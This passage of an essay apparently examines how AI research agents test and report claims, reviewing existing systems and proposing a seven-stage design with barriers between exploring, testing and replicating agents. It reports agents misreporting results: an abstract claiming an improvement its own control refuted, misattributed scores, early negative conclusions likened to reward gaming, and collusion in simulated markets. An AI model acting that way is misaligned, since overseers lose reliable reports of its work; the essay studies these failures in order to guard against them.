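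An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. An agent with too little data gets a null result by default in an ordinary test, but in an equivalence test it fails to show equivalence and has to report that the question is open.

The two tests give the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds. If it does, the effect is equivalent to zero for practical purposes. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

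Suppose an agent tests whether a new training method improves a classifier's accuracy, and decides in advance that a difference of less than one percentage point in either direction doesn't matter. The table shows three experiments, each with nine times as many runs as the one before. All three find an average gain of 0.4 points. The intervals use a normal approximation.

| Standard error | p-value, ordinary test | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
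|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −1.1 to 1.9 | Inconclusive |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.1 to 0.9 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.1 | Below 0.001 | 0.2 to 0.6 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but the first is consistent with a gain of almost two points, which would be well worth having. Only the second justifies telling other agents to stop working on the method. An agent that looked only at the p-value might report both as "no improvement".

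The agent has to fix the bounds before it sees the data. If it widened them to two points after the first experiment, that interval would fit inside them, and the agent could report the inconclusive result as a finding of equivalence. This is p-hacking in favour of a null result, and equal credit gives the agent an incentive to do it.

The theory under test can sometimes supply the bounds. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves the force of a muscle, and a scientist who suspects it does so by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units. If an experiment shows that the change is within 0.1 units, acidity alone cannot explain the loss of force. Unlike an ordinary non-significant result, this counts directly against the scientist's own hypothesis.

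### When refutation is too easy

Agents can also drop good ideas because they tested them poorly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses, which the human authors considered reasonable, but rejected them after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data.

One agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and finished with 59% of its budget for model calls unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, said it was a "huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to that conclusion.

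The researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make them more impressive. The agents started with marketable claims and "diligently retired them in favor of negative results". Some of the researchers thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to gaming the reward. The task may have encouraged this, because agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer.

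The agent may also have favoured its negative conclusion. When a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. If it checked only because the result was unwelcome, that was confirmation bias in favour of a null result.

Faulty equipment can also make a hypothesis look refuted. Maier reports that some agents in the 936-agent society plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a service refuses requests because it has received too many, and presented the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. If a script counts each refused request as a wrong answer, measured accuracy falls sharply even though the model hasn't changed.

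Experimental faults are a particular danger when agents get credit for negative results, because a broken experiment is more likely to hide an effect than to create one. A positive control, which runs the same experiment on a case with a known effect, can expose these faults, as it can in a failed replication.

### Lakatos and the young theory

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists should not abandon a new theory at its first failed prediction. He described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which its supporters may change when a prediction fails. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute it, but a century later chemists learned that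 natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these succeed, and degenerating if the changes are only ad hoc rescues in Popper's sense. He did not mean that a theory should be protected from refutation forever, but Paul Feyerabend objected that this distinction gives no practical advice without a time limit, since a degenerating programme might always recover.

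A research system can set such a limit, and a simple calculation shows why it helps to allow more than one attempt. Suppose an agent's early tests have power 0.3 and α = 0.05, and an idea that passes one must then pass a stronger test on new data, with power 0.8 and α = 0.05. If the agent drops an idea after one early failure, a true idea has a 24% chance of passing both stages. If it allows up to three independent early attempts, that chance rises to 53%. The chance that a false idea passes both stages also rises, but only from 0.25% to 0.7%.

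The final test on new data makes this patience safe. Without it, a false idea given three early attempts would pass 14% of the time. With it, the agent can protect an idea from rejection while developing it, as long as it doesn't count the early successes as confirmation.

### Were the agents rigorous but unoriginal?

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the 936 agents produced more rigorous research than humans but introduced far fewer new concepts. Both claims need qualifying.

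The claim about rigour comes from a comparison of 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the texts on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. Agent papers scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour and 2.08 higher on how well their claims matched their evidence. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replications. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly lower than the human ones, but the difference was not significant.

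The raters also saw only text, and all 21 text-only judge configurations in the study failed a basic check involving scrambled words. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. That rate is hard to reconcile with a high score for well-calibrated claims, unless the first laboratory's papers were very different from those the journal received.

Human papers scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty. The real gap may be larger, because Bao and colleagues found that AI judges rate AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than human ones.

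A second comparison found a much bigger difference. It covered continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones:

| | Agent studies (125) | Human conference papers (166) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

All of the human papers came from leading conferences, which tend to select for these features. The agent studies went through no such selection, so the table exaggerates the difference between human and agent research. Even so, most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test setting the agents had built themselves and did not go on to solve it. Equal credit may have encouraged this, since a diagnosis earns as much as a solution and takes less work, but this is a guess because there was no comparison group.

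### Other ways to give credit

Some systems award credit before anyone knows the result. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, where agent laboratories earn credit when their proposals win funding. A laboratory that proposes to test a claim can therefore earn credit whether or not the claim survives, much as a journal accepts a Registered Report before the results exist. The funder could also turn down a test that is too weak to be informative. Research City's early papers include negative results and a failed prediction, but they come from only a few rounds and have had no outside review. A laboratory's reputation may still depend on its results, which would restore part of the incentive to find positive ones.

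MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents, gives credit for checking other agents' work. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) explains that an agent can earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. This gives agents a reason to review, but if they read only the text, their objections may be as uninformative as those of the agents' journal.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes letting institutions charge for negative results. Agents built on similar models are likely to try the same ideas, so a record of dead ends would save them from repeating costly failures. Without payment, an agent might avoid risky ideas altogether. But buyers would need the confidence interval and the code as well as the verdict. If the test was weak or the equipment faulty, every agent that bought the result would abandon an idea that might have worked.

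## How should a research system be put together so that its claims survive refutation?

A research system should separate the agent that finds a claim from the agents that test it, and withhold from each tester anything that would help it reach the expected answer. Existing systems rerun code, trace numbers and review drafts, but the tester usually sees the first agent's code, data or result. A seven-stage design could close these gaps. Tests on agents support some of its parts, but no published study seems to have tested the whole design.

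### What existing systems check

The AI Scientist checks its work mainly with other language models. One critiques the code after each run, another checks the figures for faults, and an automated reviewer judges the finished paper. The reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a paper is sound. When Yamada and colleagues tested it on conference submissions, it passed 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024 and 52% of those rejected in 2025, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment.

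*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) explains that the system also repeats experiments with different random seeds. Repeats expose lucky runs, but not errors in the code or data that all the runs share. When the developers inspected the paper that had passed workshop review, they found that its training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, which a new seed would probably not have revealed.

Outsiders found further problems. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the system's first version could not get 5 of 12 ideas to run. In *ScientistOne* (2026), Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues reran programs from the second version and reproduced the score stated in the system's paper in only 5 of 12 cases. In four of the seven failures, the model writing the paper had taken a score from a different stage of the search. One of these papers overstated its result, reporting 25.39 from an ablation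 when the chosen program scored 22.79, and another understated its result. Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of the system's instructions to fit their benchmark, and they were comparing it with a system of their own.

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, and people run the experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes one agent that reviews each hypothesis using web searches and another that ranks hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates. The ranking is based on the model's own assessments of the hypotheses. For a laboratory test, oncologists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30 suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells.

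One of three further drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer worked. The most sensitive leukaemia cells responded to a dose 18 times lower than non-cancerous cells did, but two of the four leukaemia cell lines were less sensitive than the non-cancerous cells. Experts chose which drugs to test, so these figures do not show what share of all the system's hypotheses would hold up.

Edison Scientific's Kosmos analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours and cites code or a publication for every statement in its reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the supporting code or papers. The scientists judged 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analyses and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together, which are the ones most likely to count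 as discoveries. These percentages are consistent with only 19 interpretive statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

To replicate one finding, Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos's own analysis agent the same data and the claim, including the exact point at which a decline supposedly became 3.47 times faster. All five runs supported the claim, but this was a weak test because an agent given the number can look for an analysis that produces it. The team also checked the broader pattern in a separate dataset, which is better evidence.

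Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation against randomly chosen genes. They called one well supported, one uncertain and one false. Both of the firm verdicts need qualifying:

- The "false" hypothesis linked two measurements across only four cell lines. Even a perfect rank correlation between four pairs has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so the test could hardly have supported the hypothesis. "Unsupported" would be more accurate.
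- The "well supported" gene predicted a response better than all but 0.39% of 10,000 random genes. But that leaves 39 genes that did as well, and Kosmos had picked this one after seeing the same data.

None of these three systems has an agent whose main job is to refute findings by experiment. Baby-AIGS, an early system from 2024, did include a falsifying agent.

### What systems release for others to check

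Of the 24 research systems examined in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 20 (83%) release their code, but only 9 (38%) release the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. A third do not disclose how their reported results were selected.

Nine of the systems use their results to decide what to do next. In seven of these, the decision depends on an internal score or a similar automatic signal, and an eighth is presented without evidence that its loop works as claimed. The survey found outside validation within the loop only in CAMEO, a materials laboratory that predates language-model agents and chooses each experiment from physical measurements. The labels for such loops are rough, because when a second person relabelled ten systems from their abstracts, the two labellers agreed on the level of autonomy for only half of them, though they agreed on the released material for nine.

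### A reviewer that reruns the study

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system with a stronger check. An agent running GPT-6.1-Sol chooses a question, runs the study and writes the paper. A reviewer running Claude Opus 5.5, from another model family, then receives the draft with all its records, reruns the analysis and checks that the plans came before the results.

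In all five runs, the reviewer reproduced the reported numbers. It still made 40 criticisms, and the main ones were about interpretation. One study tested whether satellite data help match wetlands that have similar water levels through the year. The agent had planned a control with shuffled satellite data and a rule for qualifying its conclusion. The shuffled data did about as well as the real data, but the agent reported an improvement in the abstract without applying the rule. After the review, it wrote that it had not established an improvement.

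This reviewer caught an error that reproduction alone would have missed. But it reran the first agent's code, so a mistake in that code would survive unless the reviewer noticed it. Models from two other families later reviewed the revised papers without seeing the code or records, so they could not check the changes against the evidence. Fujimura also did not compare the first reviewer with one from the research agent's own model family.

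### Seven stages and what each one hides

The following design combines the safeguards in order. Each barrier keeps an agent from seeing something that could bias its part of the work.

| Stage | Who must not see or control what | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The exploring agent must not see the test data | Tests on agents |
| Frozen claim | The critic of the plan must not see the exploratory scores | Human science for freezing claims, argument for the barrier |
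| Registration | The exploring agent must not be able to change the plan | Human science for detailed plans, argument for a separate registrar |
| Execution | The executing agent must not know which condition is the new method | Argument alone |
| Attack | The attacker must not see the first agent's case or other critics' verdicts | Tests on agents for parts, argument for the reward |
| Replication | The replicator must not see the code, the data or the size of the effect | Tests on agents for hiding earlier work, argument for the rest |
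| Report | The writing agent must not choose which attempts to list | Tests on agents for tracing numbers, argument for the full list |

The scaffold has to enforce these barriers, for example by denying access to a file, although it cannot improve the base model's judgment. *A Society of Researchers* cites an experiment on simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a prompt against collusion brought no reliable improvement.

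### One claim from start to finish

Suppose an agent is looking for better ways to train image classifiers. It tries 60 ideas, and the best one, blurring the images during the first tenth of training, raises accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The agent suspects that blur makes the network learn shapes before textures. It may try anything because nothing it finds counts as confirmation yet. The scaffold logs every run and withholds several image collections from the agent. These collections should also come from different sources, because in the flight-delay study two thirds of the agents' average gain disappeared on data from another year.

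The agent then freezes two claims. The first is that early blur improves accuracy on new collections by at least 0.5 points, which it considers the smallest useful gain. A 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.5 supports this claim, one entirely below 0.5 refutes it, and any other result leaves the question open. The second claim is that the gain comes from learning shapes first. If so, replacing blur with random noise should improve accuracy by less than 0.5 points, so an interval entirely above 0.5 for noise would refute this explanation.

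Before the claims become final, a critic built on a different model examines the plan without seeing the exploratory scores, because seeing them might make it less demanding. In Fujimura's system, a similar critic sees the candidate questions but not the agent's scores or ranking. In all five runs, the critic's comments changed how the agent measured or compared things. In one, the agent replaced its reference data because the same errors would have affected both its method and the test of it.

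The plan then goes to the registrar, an ordinary program that the exploring agent cannot modify. It stores the claims, code, seeds and decision rules with a timestamp, and only then releases the new images for the test. Even an honest agent should not keep its own official record. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after the system condensed its conversation, and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. If a plan allows several tests, the registrar can combine their results using e-values, as POPPER does.

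A different agent runs the experiment. It sees three conditions labelled A, B and C, and is not told which is blur, noise or ordinary training. If it were told, it might look harder for bugs when blur did badly. It is allowed to repair only the code that all three conditions share.

Blur improves accuracy by 0.9 points (95% interval 0.6 to 1.2), so the first claim survives. The gain is less than half the original 2.1 points, probably because the agent had picked the best of 60 ideas. But noise also improves accuracy, by 1.0 points (0.7 to 1.3), which refutes the explanation about shapes.

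Next, an attacking agent receives the claims, code, data and logs. It does not see the first agent's arguments or other critics' verdicts, because it might defer to them. For each attack, it registers a test and a prediction, and the registrar runs the test. The agent is rewarded only for a valid refutation. If a valid refutation earns 1 point and a failed attack loses c points, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above c/(1 + c), which is 20% for c = 0.25 and 50% for c = 1. A low penalty suits claims where a missed error would do great harm, but it also brings more false alarms.

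The attacker finds near-copies of training images in one of the new collections and predicts that the gain will disappear without them. The registrar removes them and the gain hardly changes, so the attacker pays for the test. If the attack had succeeded, the registrar would have repeated it on new data, since an attacker that tries enough tests will eventually succeed by chance. *A Society of Researchers* describes the closest existing arrangement. Its sceptics compete for funding to refute other agents' results and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

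The replicating agent receives only the first claim and the definitions needed to test it. It writes its own code, uses its own images, and does not know how large a gain the first agent found. Its program first passes a positive control that uses a training method already known to work. The agent then finds that blur changes accuracy by 0.1 points (−0.2 to 0.4), which refutes the claim.

A comparison of the two programs shows why. The first agent's code ran the early phase as a separate training session, and starting the second session reset the learning rate, which controls how fast the network changes. The reset happened with both blur and noise, but not with ordinary training, and it produced the gain. The attacker had read that code and missed the problem, and a replicator that reused the code would have confirmed the claim.

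*A Society of Researchers* reports a case in which one laboratory of agents rebuilt another's entire training pipeline. The rebuilt pipeline's baseline differed greatly from the original, so the laboratory compared every result with its own control. It found an advantage more than twice as large as the original. Independent code can therefore strengthen a claim as well as refute it, but other laboratories that tested the same claim did not all agree.

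Finally, a program compiles the report from the registrar's records, listing the 60 exploratory ideas, both frozen claims, the test, the failed attack and the failed replication. A writing agent explains these entries but cannot decide which number comes first or leave anything out. Meng and colleagues built a system that ties each statement to its evidence, and the reported score was reproducible in all 12 of its papers that they checked. Yet one of its papers described a search guided by a language model when the code contained no such model, so the method descriptions need checking too.

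The agent should earn as much credit for the refuted blur claim as it would for a confirmed one. The easiest way to ensure this is to award credit for the registered plan. Resetting the learning rate is now a new idea, and the agent has to freeze it and then test it on images that no earlier stage has used.

### What one replication removes

In the opening example, an agent that made ten independent tries at each of 1,000 hypotheses reported about 361 false claims and 100 true ones. One independent replication of each claim, with α = 0.05 and power 0.8, would leave about 18 false claims and 80 true ones, reducing the share of false claims from 78% to 18%.

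This works because the false claims in the example arose by chance, and a chance result rarely recurs when the experiment is repeated. If some of the 361 instead come from an error that the replicator also makes, such as using the same faulty baseline, the replicator will confirm those claims.

| Share of false claims due to a shared error | False claims left | True claims left | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
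| None | 18 | 80 | 18% |
| 10% | 52 | 80 | 40% |
| 25% | 104 | 80 | 56% |
| 50% | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| All | 361 | 80 | 82% |

A shared error behind only one in ten false claims more than doubles the proportion of surviving claims that are false. If the replicator shares every error, replication does harm because it removes 20 true claims and no false ones.

The agent that replicates a finding should run on a different model from the agent that produced it and, where possible, use a different method, because models often agree when they are wrong. Hiding the original code from the replicator helps, but two agents can still write the same mistake independently. More data would not remove an error they share, because the replicator would make the same error more precisely.

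### How to divide the budget

Replication is cheap compared with exploration in this example. The ten tries at each hypothesis take 10,000 tests, while replicating all 461 reported claims takes only 461 more if each test costs the same. Fewer tries per hypothesis would save much more:

| Tries per hypothesis | Exploratory tests | Replications | True claims left | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
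| 1 | 1,000 | 125 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 184 | 77 | 4 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 461 | 80 | 18 |

Going from two tries to ten adds more than 8,000 tests and about three true claims. With the last row's total budget, the system could instead test about 9,300 hypotheses once each and replicate every success, which would leave about 595 true claims and 21 false ones. This assumes the additional hypotheses are as likely to be true as the first 1,000, which may not hold if the agent has already tested its best ideas.

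Making the replication stronger also helps. With about 1.7 times as much data, a replication can use α = 0.005 and keep its power at 0.8. It would leave about 80 true claims and only 2 false ones. Two ordinary replications in a row would leave 1 false claim but only 64 true ones, because each misses some true effects.

Attempts to refute claims are hard to budget for because nobody knows in advance how many errors there are. It makes sense to run quick automatic checks on every claim first, such as tracing its numbers, and save thorough refutation attempts for claims that other work will build on. To learn whether these attempts are worthwhile, the system can include some claims with planted errors and some known to be sound, and count how many of each it refutes. As with other checkers, results on planted errors would probably overstate how well the system finds real ones.

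### When each test needs a laboratory

In a laboratory, the budget may cover only a few tests. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that as ideas become almost free, the cost of physical tests will limit research. It recommends using simulations to filter ideas before experiments, but not to replace the experiments, because simulations simplify reality and agents are good at exploiting their flaws.

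Suppose a laboratory can test 50 of the 461 claims, with the same α and power as before. If it picks them at random, it will confirm about 9 true claims and 2 false ones. If a cheap, independent check on existing data first cuts the list to 98, the same 50 tests will confirm about 33 true claims and probably no more than one false one. The check removes chance findings but not confounded ones, so the laboratory tests should focus on changing the supposed cause.

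Some laboratories already start with checks that need fewer resources. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory in which agents study a question through theory, computation and experiment. The agents can reject one another's work, and a safety agent must approve each experiment before it starts.

In laboratory work, a contaminated chemical or a badly calibrated instrument can mislead two agents even if they wrote their code independently. The second test should therefore use different equipment and newly prepared material, ideally in another laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that when ChemAgents, a chemistry system, completed a task in a new laboratory, this showed that it could carry out the procedure there but did not independently confirm the product. For safety, the second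 laboratory may need the original protocol for dangerous steps, but it does not need to know the expected result. The registrar can label the samples with codes and withhold the key until the measurements are complete.

In a laboratory, the attacker should also do more of its work before the experiment, examining the registered plan while adding a missing control still requires only one more sample. A late objection may mean months of extra work, and the original samples may be gone, whereas in machine learning the registrar can run another test overnight.
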